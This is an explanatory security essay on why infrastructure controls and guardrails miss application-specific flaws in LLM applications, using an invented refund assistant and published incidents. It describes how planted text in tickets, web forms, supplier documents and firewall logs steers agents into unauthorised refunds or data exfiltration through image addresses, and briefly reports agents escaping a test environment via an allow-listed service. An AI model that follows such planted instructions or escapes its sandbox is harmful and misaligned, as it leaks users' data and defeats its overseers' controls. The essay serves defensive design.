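# Why infrastructure controls and guardrails miss application-specific attacks on LLM systems

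## An LLM application and the controls around it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM application is software that connects an LLM to users, data sources and tools. Support chatbots, email assistants and coding agents are examples. The model handles the language, and ordinary code around it fetches documents, queries databases, moves money and sends email.

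Companies mostly protect LLM applications with controls they already use elsewhere or can buy. A firewall filters web traffic, an auditor checks the cloud settings against a written standard, and a filter scores prompts for signs of attack. These are infrastructure-level controls, which are much the same for many applications and are not designed around any one application's rules. An application can pass all three and still leak data or pay the wrong person, because some weaknesses, called application-specific flaws, exist only in that application's own logic, prompts, permissions or data flows. Whether a control could catch one of these flaws depends on where the control sits and what passes through it.

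### One request through the refund assistant

The refund assistant is an invented example of an LLM application that handles customer support for a shop. It reads customers' messages and suppliers' documents, searches the order records, issues refunds of up to £100 per call without approval, and sends email. It does all of this through one service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. A web firewall sits in front of the assistant, its cloud configuration has passed an audit, and a prompt filter scores text before it reaches the model.

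A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back.

1. The website passes the message to the application's code, which assembles the model's context, meaning all the text that the model will process for this request. The context contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the shop's developers), the customer's message, and any documents that the code has retrieved, here the kettle supplier's returns sheet.
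2. The model processes the context and produces text. Sometimes that text is a reply. Sometimes it is a tool call, a request in an agreed format that the application then executes. In this case the model first composes a search for the customer's order.
3. The application runs the search under the service account, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.
4. The model composes a second tool call, with an order number and an amount, and the application hands it to the payment interface. The payment interface is a sink, a component where model output takes effect. The order database is another, and so is the browser that displays the reply.
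5. The model writes a reply, the application shows it to the customer, and a third tool call emails a confirmation.

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes a similar path for its Copilot assistants: input, grounding (the retrieval of the organisation's own data), processing by the model, response, and post-processing, where Microsoft applies safety filters before it displays the output. The refund assistant differs because its tool calls run before any final reply exists, so a filter that read only the reply would run after the refund had been issued.

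The model only writes text, and other components act on that text to reach the database or the bank. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe this arrangement for web applications in general. The model turns natural language into database queries, web requests or page content, which conventional components then process. The paper argues that the model usually adds no new low-level vulnerability, and that problems start when one of those components treats the model's output as trusted. It therefore attributes the flaw to how the application connects its components, although it also reports that models differed considerably in how easily an attacker could exploit it.

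### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

The model has no built-in division between instructions and data, even though the developers of the refund assistant think of the system prompt as instructions and the returns sheet as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published in December 2025, explains this by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that web developers know well.

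SQL is the language applications use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form field, the application pastes the text into a query, and the database executes part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the database a query with blanks and supplies the values separately. The database determines what the command is before it uses any of the values, so nothing an attacker enters as a value can become a command.

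An LLM prompt has no equivalent of the blanks in a parameterised query. The system prompt, the customer's message and the returns sheet all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and the model processes them all in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can mark the returns sheet as data, train the model to prioritise the system prompt, or try to detect hostile text before it arrives. David C accepts that such measures can lower the risk, but notes that each adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one itself. The post concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix the problem in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

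Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give the now-standard formal version in *SoK*, writing the context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ the set of data segments, such as retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. An attacker places some text $x$ in the context. The injection is direct if $x$ goes into $u$ and indirect if it goes into a segment of $d$.

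In the refund assistant, a direct injection comes from a customer who words a message so that the model grants a refund the shop's policy forbids. An indirect injection could come from a supplier whose returns sheet contains a passage addressed to the model. The supplier doesn't need to use the chat window or have an account with the shop. David C's own example is a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter uses the tool as usual, and the software runs normally.

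The attacker's problem, in Damianakis and Psounis's notation, is to find the text that does best on

$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr\big[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}\big]$$

where $R$ is the model's response to the context with $x$ in it, $O$ is what the attacker wants, and JUDGE is a fixed test of whether $R$ achieves $O$ in violation of the application's rules. A probability appears because models sample their output, so the same text can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

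Model vendors rank the sources of text. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, the developer's prompt outranks the end user's message, and retrieved documents and tool outputs carry no authority. Even extensive training on this ranking does not create the missing boundary. It lowers the probability in the formula for texts that resemble those in the training, but an attacker can look for others. A parameterised query makes the corresponding probability zero for every $x$ that anyone could write. Damianakis and Psounis report from earlier measurements that widely used models still do not reliably separate instructions from data.

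Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking and is easily confused with it. Jailbreaking targets the model's safety training and tries to draw out content that the model's maker taught it to refuse. Many injections, though, break only the application's rules. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of an attacker who steers a support bot into recommending a competitor. A £90 refund to someone who returned nothing also breaks only the application's rules, because no model provider has trained its model to treat refunds as harmful.

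### The confused deputy

The effect of an injection depends on what the application can do. In the example, the supplier cannot issue refunds, but the refund assistant can. If the supplier's document leads the model to generate a refund call, the application executes it under the service account, and the payment interface receives a request that the account is authorized to make.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The pattern is much older than LLMs, and developers can remove it from ordinary software, for instance by making the component check whose request it is serving. David C argues that LLMs differ because they are "inherently confusable". Nothing in the prompt reliably identifies whose wishes a sentence expresses, so developers cannot remove the confusion from the model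 and have to limit its consequences, mainly through deterministic safeguards outside the model.

To judge the worst case, the post also recommends assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. For the refund assistant, that means a stranger could search every customer's orders, send email in the shop's name and pay out up to £100 at a time. This probably overstates the risk on an average day, since most injection attempts fail, but it is still the right assumption for design because the attacker can try again.

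The single service account makes this worse. Every call arrives under the same login, so the order database cannot distinguish a search made for the customer in the chat from one triggered by a supplier's document.

### Where the three controls sit

The shop's web firewall is a perimeter control, which inspects traffic that crosses the network or web boundary. Here, that traffic is the customer's request on its way to step 1. Configuration compliance compares system settings, such as who can open a storage folder or whether logging is on, with a written baseline. This check runs between requests, and no customer's message passes through it. A guardrail inspects prompts, responses or tool calls, usually with a classifier or a second model that scores each one so the application can block some of them. The shop's prompt filter is a guardrail that runs just before step 2. AWS's *Four security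 principles for agentic AI systems* describes the company's own guardrail product as using small classifier models to inspect prompts and responses for problems such as prompt injection.

A guardrail is an infrastructure-level control, like the firewall, if the shop buys it or switches it on with the vendor's standard categories, because it then applies the same test to a refund assistant as to a recipe bot. It becomes part of the application when the shop's developers rewrite it to enforce the shop's own rules, such as blocking any refund to a card other than the one that paid for the order. The underlying software may be identical in both cases.

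AWS uses the term "infrastructure-level" differently, which can mislead readers. It applies the term to deterministic controls outside the model's reasoning, including a gateway that checks tool calls down to individual parameters. By the definition above, the gateway as AWS ships it is infrastructure, while a policy inside it that limits which orders a given customer may have refunded is an application control. AWS's advice to put such rules outside the model is sound under either definition, but a company that installs the gateway without writing the policy has only a generic control.

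### Who owns what

Cloud providers publish documents that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Microsoft splits an AI application into three layers: the platform, which runs the model; the application built on it; and usage, meaning what people do with the application. How the work is divided depends on what the customer buys. Microsoft handles most of the application layer for a company that rents a finished assistant, but a company that builds its own on a managed platform or rented machines, as the owner of the refund assistant has done, is responsible for the choice of model, the prompts, the links to business systems, the plugin configuration and the application's safety systems.

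Microsoft's training page *Describe the shared responsibility model* adds two duties that stay with the customer under every type of service. The customer must make its own configuration choices and address prompt injection with input validation, access controls and monitoring. Taken with the NCSC's post, this means the customer is responsible for a risk it can reduce but not remove.

Microsoft treats the customer as one party. Inside a company there are usually at least two teams, and for the refund assistant the division commonly looks like this:

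| Part of the system | Usual owner |
|---|---|
| Data centre, host machines, isolation between the cloud's customers | Cloud provider |
| The model, its safety training, a published account of its weaknesses | Model provider |
| Web firewall, cloud settings, prompt filter in its standard form | The shop's platform team |
| System prompt, document retrieval, tools and their permissions, refund rules | The shop's application team |

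All three infrastructure-level controls are in the third row, and the application-specific flaws are in the fourth. The platform team can do its job perfectly without ever learning the refund rules.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a very similar case. A prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that keeps the damage from spreading. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, the input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, deciding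 what the chatbot could reach and responding to the incident. CoSAI expects that without such a division of responsibility, each party will blame another.

CoSAI's principle is that every component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own tables include an exception. On a managed platform, the customer owns the system prompt, but responsibility for retrieved documents is listed as "shared". In the refund assistant, those documents include the supplier's returns sheet, so an indirect injection arrives through a component with no single owner. The shop has to decide for itself who is accountable for that component. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to establish before deployment who owns such a system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

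Some risk remains even if every owner does everything on the list. This residual risk is what is left when the chosen controls are in place and working, so it excludes faults such as an expired firewall licence or a filter that somebody switched off. David C tells security teams and risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, because no product or appliance fully removes it. The shop could have a running firewall, a clean audit and a filter that scored every prompt, and a sentence in a supplier's document could still trigger a £100 refund. If the shop cannot tolerate that risk, the NCSC's advice is that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job.

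## Why a control cannot enforce a rule that depends on what it does not see

Two chats with the refund assistant can end in the same refund call, even though the shop allows only the person who placed an order to have the refund. In one chat, the woman who placed order 4417 asks for her £90 back as a voucher. In the other, a stranger who read the order number off a discarded delivery label asks for the same thing. Both times, the model writes a call containing the order number, the amount and the word "voucher", and the application sends it under its one service account. The payment interface returns a voucher code, which the assistant shows in the chat. A gateway that checks calls on their way to the payment interface receives the same bytes from the same account in both cases, so it cannot allow the owner's refund and block the stranger's.

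### The argument and its error bound

Let $e$ be an execution, everything that happens while the application handles one request, including who is logged in and what the databases contain. A control receives only part of this, the observation $O(e)$, and applies a decision rule $d$ that turns each observation into "allow" or "block". Suppose $e_1$ is permitted, $e_2$ is forbidden, and $O(e_1) = O(e_2)$. Then $d(O(e_1)) = d(O(e_2))$, so the control either wrongly blocks $e_1$ or wrongly allows $e_2$. This is true whether $d$ is a list of patterns, a classifier trained on a billion refund calls or the best model on the market, because its output depends only on $O(e)$.

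The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. For an observation $o$, a control that allows is wrong with probability $P(\text{forbidden} \mid o)$, and a control that blocks is wrong with probability $P(\text{permitted} \mid o)$. A control that tosses a weighted coin gets a weighted average of the two, which is never below the smaller. So for every rule

$$P(\text{error} \mid o)\ \ge\ \min\{P(\text{forbidden} \mid o),\ P(\text{permitted} \mid o)\}.$$

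Suppose strangers make 20 of every 1,000 refund calls that look like this one. Blocking all the calls refuses 980 legitimate customers, while allowing them all pays 20 strangers, so the bound is 0.02. The gateway with the fewest errors therefore allows every call, and is right 98% of the time without stopping any of the strangers. Costs can change which option is better, but the gateway still has to treat all 1,000 calls alike. If a wrong payout costs £90 and a wrong refusal costs £5 in staff time, allowing everything costs £1,800 and blocking everything costs £4,900. Blocking becomes cheaper only when strangers make more than about 5.3% of the calls.

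A control can also fail in this way when the two requests look different to it. The shop's web firewall receives different session cookies from the owner and the stranger, but it has no access to the order database, which records who placed order 4417. In a second shop with identical traffic, the other person could have placed the order, and the firewall would then need to make the opposite decisions from the same information.

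### Older forms of the argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark made a version of this argument about communication networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their end-to-end argument is that some functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends of the connection. A network can provide a partial version of these functions, which may improve performance.

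"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network might damage a packet, the disk might misread the file, or a program might garble the data while copying it between buffers. A network that checks every packet protects against only the first of these errors. The file-transfer program still has to compare a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) of the copy with one of the original. Once it does, the network's own checks only reduce the number of retries.

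Saltzer and colleagues also describe what happened at MIT when programmers relied on the partial version. A set of local networks checked each packet on every hop between gateways, so application programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the checks did not protect data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, even though every packet check worked as designed. The owners had to repair the files by hand from old printed listings.

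A network can discard the second copy of a packet that it delivers twice. But if an application repeats a request because it got no answer, the repeat looks like a new message to the network, and only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. Likewise, a customer who asks the refund assistant twice for the same refund produces two well-formed calls. Someone would have to check the shop's refund records to find that it owes only one payment.

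The 1984 paper mostly concerns accidents. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) applied similar reasoning to attackers in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. They studied intrusion detection systems, which passively watch network traffic for suspicious patterns, and called that method of collecting data "fundamentally flawed". Their abstract gives two reasons. The traffic does not contain enough information to establish what is happening on the machines that receive it, and a passive monitor fails open, so traffic keeps flowing if somebody disables it. The first reason extends the observation argument to attackers, who can look for traffic that the monitor and the receiving machine interpret differently.

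A prompt filter for a model has a similar limitation. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes an email assistant that sorted incoming messages by rules its users had written, such as sending invoices to the finance department. An outsider could add a remark to an email thread that read like ordinary labelling. The assistant used the labels to choose a rule, so the outsider controlled where the message went. A filter looking for hostile language would miss the remark, because it was harmful only in combination with that assistant's routing rules. Vissers's company, Blue41, sells a competing kind of monitoring, and the post reports no measurements, so it is evidence that such a flaw can exist but gives little indication of how common it is.

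### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that saw every step of the application could not enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a system run and stop it when it is about to break a policy. These mechanisms include firewalls and reference monitors (components that check each access to a resource). Schneider treats a policy as a test on the whole set $\Pi$ of a system's possible executions, and shows that a monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold.

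1. The policy judges each execution separately. There is some test $\hat{P}$ on single executions such that the system complies exactly when $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ holds for every $\sigma$ in $\Pi$.
2. Later steps cannot redeem a violation. If $\hat{P}$ fails for a partial execution, it fails for every continuation, because a monitor has no knowledge of the future.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ fails, it already fails for some first $i$ steps of $\sigma$.

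Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider gives the example of an enforceable ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops any send in the second.

Like access control, the shop's refund rule is a safety property, because a single refund call violates it if the customer in the chat did not place the order. Schneider's theorem therefore does not rule out enforcing it with a monitor. A monitor that received the login session and the order records could enforce the rule exactly, but the shop's gateway receives neither.

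Schneider also shows that monitors used together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an execution gets through if each monitor would have allowed it alone. Adding more generic controls therefore helps with the refund rule only if one of them blocks the stranger's call under its own policy. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the class of monitors to those that can suppress or insert actions, which can enforce more policies than monitors that only stop the program. Such a monitor might hold back a refund call and insert a request for a manager's approval, but somebody still has to specify which calls to hold.

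Some rules fail the first condition, and a control can't enforce them even if it sees everything the running application does. Suppose a stranger asks the assistant about a parcel at a neighbour's address. If the neighbour has an order, the assistant replies that it can't discuss it, and if there is none, it replies that it can't find one. A filter could read either reply in full without finding any private data, but the stranger still learns whether the neighbour has an order, because the reply would have been different otherwise.

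Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the general treatment. They call a condition on single executions a trace property and a condition on the whole set of executions a hyperproperty. All the information-flow policies they investigated turned out to be hyperproperties and not trace properties. One of them, observational determinism, requires of the set $T$ of a system's executions that

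$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t[0] =_L t'[0]\ \Rightarrow\ t \approx_L t',$$

which means that if two executions start out the same as far as an unprivileged user can tell, they must also continue the same as far as that user can tell. The assistant's two refusals break this condition as a pair.

Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty, which also matters to anyone who updates a model. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit leaks it every time, even though the original could have produced the same outputs.

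A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the shop wants. For example, the assistant could give the same refusal for every order number that does not belong to the logged-in customer, whether or not the order exists. This closes the leak, but a customer who mistypes her own order number no longer learns that she mistyped it. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow all enforce a stricter rule of this kind, which may also forbid acceptable executions.

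### The same action for different purposes

Even a simple action can be right or wrong depending on why the user wants it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, which is appropriate when the user has asked to clear out junk but may be wrong when the user has asked for a summary. A fixed policy has to allow deletion for both tasks or forbid it for both, because it does not see the user's purpose.

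Conseca, a proposed system, has a language model write a new policy for each task. This model receives the user's request and some context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's name and the list of email addresses, but never the contents of incoming mail. It returns rules for each tool. For a request to answer urgent work email, the rules allowed sending email only from the user's own account, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and they forbade all deletion. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the rules, so an injection that takes over the main model cannot override the check.

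Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 invented office tasks. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and 0 with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a particular employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding during every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever urgent emails requested. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail, and the permissive fixed policy would not have stopped it.

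This small test used one planted message, and the paper calls its results preliminary. The paper also names two limits that a better model would not fully remove. The policy depends on how well the policy-writing model understands what the user wants, and that model cannot anticipate actions that depend on untrusted data. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the correct policy depends on an email that the policy-writing model must not read. Letting it read the email would make the policy more accurate but would also let anyone who can send email influence the policy.

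### What the theorems about filters prove

In the examples so far, the control lacked some fact. A prompt filter often receives the whole text but may still fail because working out what the text will do takes too much computation. Two groups of researchers have proved results about this problem, and readers should know the assumptions behind both before applying the results to a shop.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. LLMs read and write programs, so no filter can judge every such program by its behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cites the long history of malware detection as evidence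 that the problem is still hard in practice.

Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies, that the user can undo it, and that the filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformation was used. Any innocent-looking output might then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that must block every output that might be forbidden has to allow everything or nothing. The theorem depends on counting an output as forbidden however unlikely its hidden meaning is, whereas the bound above weighs each case by its probability and could be close to zero for an ordinary reply about a kettle. Glukhov and colleagues also say that this result does not cover filters that read the input and output together.

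Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, allow the filter to read the full prompt but give it less computing time than the model. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. A standard one asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can take a shortcut, and, as far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do about $t$ squarings one after another. If $t$ is within the model's budget and beyond the filter's, a prompt can carry content that the model can recover and the filter cannot detect. The paper proves that for some models there are harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones. In the terms used above, the two observations are no longer equal, but no filter with that budget can find the difference.

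The theorem applies only to "some models". Its proof constructs a model that looks for such puzzles and acts on what it finds. The paper acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived, but notes that contrived weaknesses have turned real before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that took over $60 million through a flaw people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. A companion theorem on output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but it relies on a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can access. None of these theorems gives an error rate for the shop's prompt filter.

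Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems give that conclusion some support for filters that have to judge whether text is harmful. They do not apply to a check that compares the logged-in customer with the name on the order. That check needs one database lookup and no understanding of the prompt, and it gives the same answer however the stranger persuaded the model. The theorems therefore do not conflict with David C's advice to put deterministic safeguards outside the model.

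### Giving the control more context

In principle, giving the control the information it lacks solves the problem. Adding to what a control observes cannot raise its lowest achievable error, because the control can always ignore the addition. That error falls to zero once the observation determines whether the execution is permitted.

The refund gateway first needs the customer's identity, which the application has to attach from the login session. If the model writes the customer's name into the call, an injection that changes the order number can change the name too, and the gateway is then checking one piece of attacker-influenced text against another. The gateway also needs the order records to look up who placed order 4417. If the shop's policy limits refunds to 30 days and one per item, the gateway needs delivery dates and past refunds as well, plus a record of the exceptions managers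 have granted. The gateway now works, but it contains a second copy of the shop's refund rules and is no longer a generic control.

This requires the application team to explain its rules to the platform team that runs the gateway, and both teams must update their copies when the refund window moves from 30 days to 60. The gateway also holds personal data that it didn't hold before. Saltzer and colleagues warned that when a shared layer provides a function, applications that don't need it still incur its overhead. The recipe bot behind the same gateway, for example, would now wait for order lookups it doesn't need.

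Generating the rules automatically moves some of the work but does not remove it. Conseca's policy-writing step can add seconds to each task, and Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it would allow each of a thousand emails that together flood an inbox. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents CSAgent, which automates much of the policy writing for agents that operate a computer. The paper still calls for an automated tool to test whether the policies are complete, and it describes the need to analyse an application's source code as a possible obstacle to adoption.

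Some of the missing context is not recorded in any computer. If the woman who placed order 4417 is lying about the cracked lid, her request is identical to an honest one in every record the shop has. The error bound therefore applies to the application's own code as well as to the gateway. The shop can ask for a photograph, which adds to the observation, or it can accept some false claims.

### Rules that generic controls enforce exactly

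By the same argument, a generic control can enforce a rule without error if its observation alone determines whether an execution is permitted. It needs no information about the products or customers involved. The table applies this test to the refund assistant, assuming that each control is in the path of the actions it governs.

| Rule | What a control must observe | Can a generic control enforce it exactly? |
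|---|---|---|
| No single refund above £100 | The amount in the call | Yes |
| At most 40 refunds a day | A running count of calls | Yes |
| The service account may not delete orders | The account and the operation | Yes |
| The assistant connects only to listed addresses | The destination | Yes |
| Only the person who placed the order gets the refund | The login session and the order records | Only with the application's data |
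| Replies reveal nothing about other people's orders | What the assistant would have replied had the records been different | No, but a stricter rule can stand in |
| The lid was really cracked | The kettle | No |

The first two rules are worth having even though neither identifies a thief. The daily count limits the assistant's payouts to £4,000 a day, whoever is asking. Without it, a stranger with 200 order numbers could collect up to £20,000 in calls of £100 each. However, it also blocks real customers on a day with more than 40 honest claims.

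## Network and web perimeter controls

Perimeter controls consist mostly of rules that a generic control can enforce exactly, such as a limit on which addresses the assistant may contact. They determine which machines may open a connection, which requests resemble a known attack and where outgoing traffic may go. The refund assistant has a web firewall. A larger company would probably use several of the other controls in this table, including some deeper inside the system.

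| Control | What it inspects | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Web requests from the internet, with their headers, cookies and body | Patterns of known attacks, number of requests per client | Forwards or blocks the request, and logs it |
| AI gateway | The application's calls to the model, and sometimes to tools | Credentials, permitted models, token budgets | Forwards or refuses the call, and logs it |
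| Private networking | The source and destination of each connection | Routes and address rules | The connection opens or fails |
| Outbound allow-list | The destination of each outgoing connection | Whether the destination is on a list | The connection opens or fails |
| Browser content security policy | The address of each image, script or other resource that a web page tries to load | A list that the website sends with the page | The browser loads the resource or refuses |
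| Code sandbox | File, network and system operations of running code | Permissions that somebody set before the code started | The operation succeeds or fails |

Many web firewalls add up points before they block anything. With the widely used OWASP Core Rule Set, the firewall blocks a request if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i \ge \tau,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if rule $i$ matches the request and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the number of points for that rule, and $\tau$ is the threshold. By default a match on a critical rule is worth five points and the threshold is five, so one such match is enough. A message about a kettle with a cracked lid scores zero, and so does the same message from someone whose kettle is fine.

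The web firewall inspects only web requests, so it never receives a returns sheet that the supplier sends by email. The AI gateway handles the assembled prompt, which includes the sheet, but its standard rules cover only credentials and cost. Some gateways also pass the prompt to a classifier, which is a guardrail. The content security policy operates in the customer's browser, too late to stop a refund.

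A code sandbox matters only for applications that run code the model has written, for example to add up a spreadsheet. The refund assistant does not need one, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, does need one.

### What perimeter controls stop

The software around a model has the same kinds of bugs as other server software, and perimeter controls work well against attacks on it. A model server is a program that loads a model and answers requests for text. If a company leaves one on the open internet without a login, strangers can run their own work on it at the company's expense. Private networking prevents this because strangers can't connect to the server.

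In May 2025, the US cyber agency CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications, to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Outsiders couldn't reach servers that accepted connections only from inside the company, even before the company installed the update. For servers that accepted outside connections, a firewall rule could block the known malicious request until the update was installed.

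CISA's catalogue has no category for LLM software, so any count of LLM entries depends on which products one includes. Even a careful count would be a poor measure of application-specific flaws, because the catalogue accepts only vulnerabilities with a CVE number, an identifier from the public register of software flaws. A mistake in one shop's refund rules would not normally get one.

Floods of requests are more expensive for LLM applications than for most websites, because each request costs money to process. If a message to the refund assistant costs the shop 2p in model fees, a script that sends 50 messages a second costs £3,600 an hour. A limit of 20 messages a minute per client reduces this to £24, but an attacker with many addresses can stay under the limit on each one. The gateway's daily token budget still caps the bill, but it also cuts off real customers once it is used up.

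Perimeter controls are software and can fail. The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz took control of a gateway inside Microsoft's database service. According to Wiz, the attack could reach even databases that customers had isolated from the internet, because the same gateway enforced the isolation. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of the report in November 2025, completed the longer-term fix in July 2026 and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft stores Copilot conversation histories in the service, so a flaw there can put an LLM application's data at risk even if the application is secure.

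### Harmful text in ordinary traffic

A prompt injection doesn't need a malformed request. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets. Costello put an instruction to AI agents in the text of a ticket. The agent that read it then used other agents, which had access to customer records and email, to send out data from somebody else's ticket. The whole attack was in the ticket's text, which arrived in the kind of traffic the system was built to receive.

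ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Firewall vendors write rules for known vulnerabilities, but ServiceNow considers this behaviour a feature and the attack is a paragraph of English, so they have no distinctive request to match.

A firewall can block a malicious request and still pass the attacker's text to an AI agent through its logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an August 2026 demonstration by Tenet Security in which Cloudflare's web firewall blocked a malicious request and copied its text into the log. When an analyst later asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent read the attacker's text. The agent had permission to change the company's domain settings,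 which direct web traffic and email. Tenet says the technique worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code.

The firewall worked as intended here, blocking the request before it reached the website and logging it. The fault was in giving one agent access to both the log and the domain settings. Tenet's headline claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable is much weaker than the demonstration. Tenet supports it with the share of these companies that use each product, such as 42% for Cloudflare, but many of them may not have an agent with both kinds of access.

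### Data leaving by permitted routes

Most applications need to send data out to be useful. The refund assistant has to email customers at whatever addresses they use, so the shop cannot list the permitted recipients in advance. An outbound allow-list will include the shop's mail server, but every email goes to that server first, so the list cannot restrict who receives it.

Attackers can also exfiltrate data through the replies a model displays. When a page includes an image, the browser sends the image's full address, including any data in it, to the server that hosts the image. If an injection leads the model to put an order history into an image address, the server's owner receives it as soon as the reply appears. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, traces the technique to Johann Rehberger's June 2023 demonstration against a Bing agent. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot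 that researchers disclosed in 2025, used it too.

A content security policy is a reasonable defence because it makes the browser block images from unapproved servers. But an approved server may forward what it receives. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a chain of three flaws that worked this way. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, and a Bing feature then fetched an attacker's address that contained the stolen data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

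Outbound allow-lists for servers have the same weakness. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that if an attacker can take over a listed service, the application can reach everything that service can contact. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment through the only service on its allow-list.

Security companies found and demonstrated the three flaws below. The demonstrations show that each route out existed, but not how often criminals used it.

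#### ForcedLeak (2025)

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work on their customer and sales records. A standard Salesforce feature, Web-to-Lead, stores what visitors type into a public website form as a sales enquiry. Researchers at Noma Security found that text in such a form could redirect an agent when an employee later asked it to process the enquiry. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma reported the flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, on 28 July 2025.

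The Agentforce agent looked up other customer data and put it into an image address. Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from loading that image. But a domain on the policy's allowlist had expired, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that anyone could buy it for $5. The browser found the domain's name on the allowlist, which didn't record who owned the domain.

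According to Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, Salesforce took back the domain and added a control called Trusted URLs to Agentforce. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* dates the patches to 8 September 2025 and says they stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce also advised customers, Dataconomy reports, to add any outside address their agents needed, such as a feedback form, to the trusted list, and someone has to monitor each of those domains.

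#### SalesBleed (2026)

A year later, Zenity's researchers extracted data from Agentforce through the same public form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the flaws, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026. An outsider submitted an enquiry, and an agent processed it during normal work, then collected company names and deal sizes from other records. The outsider needed no Salesforce login, and no employee had to click a link.

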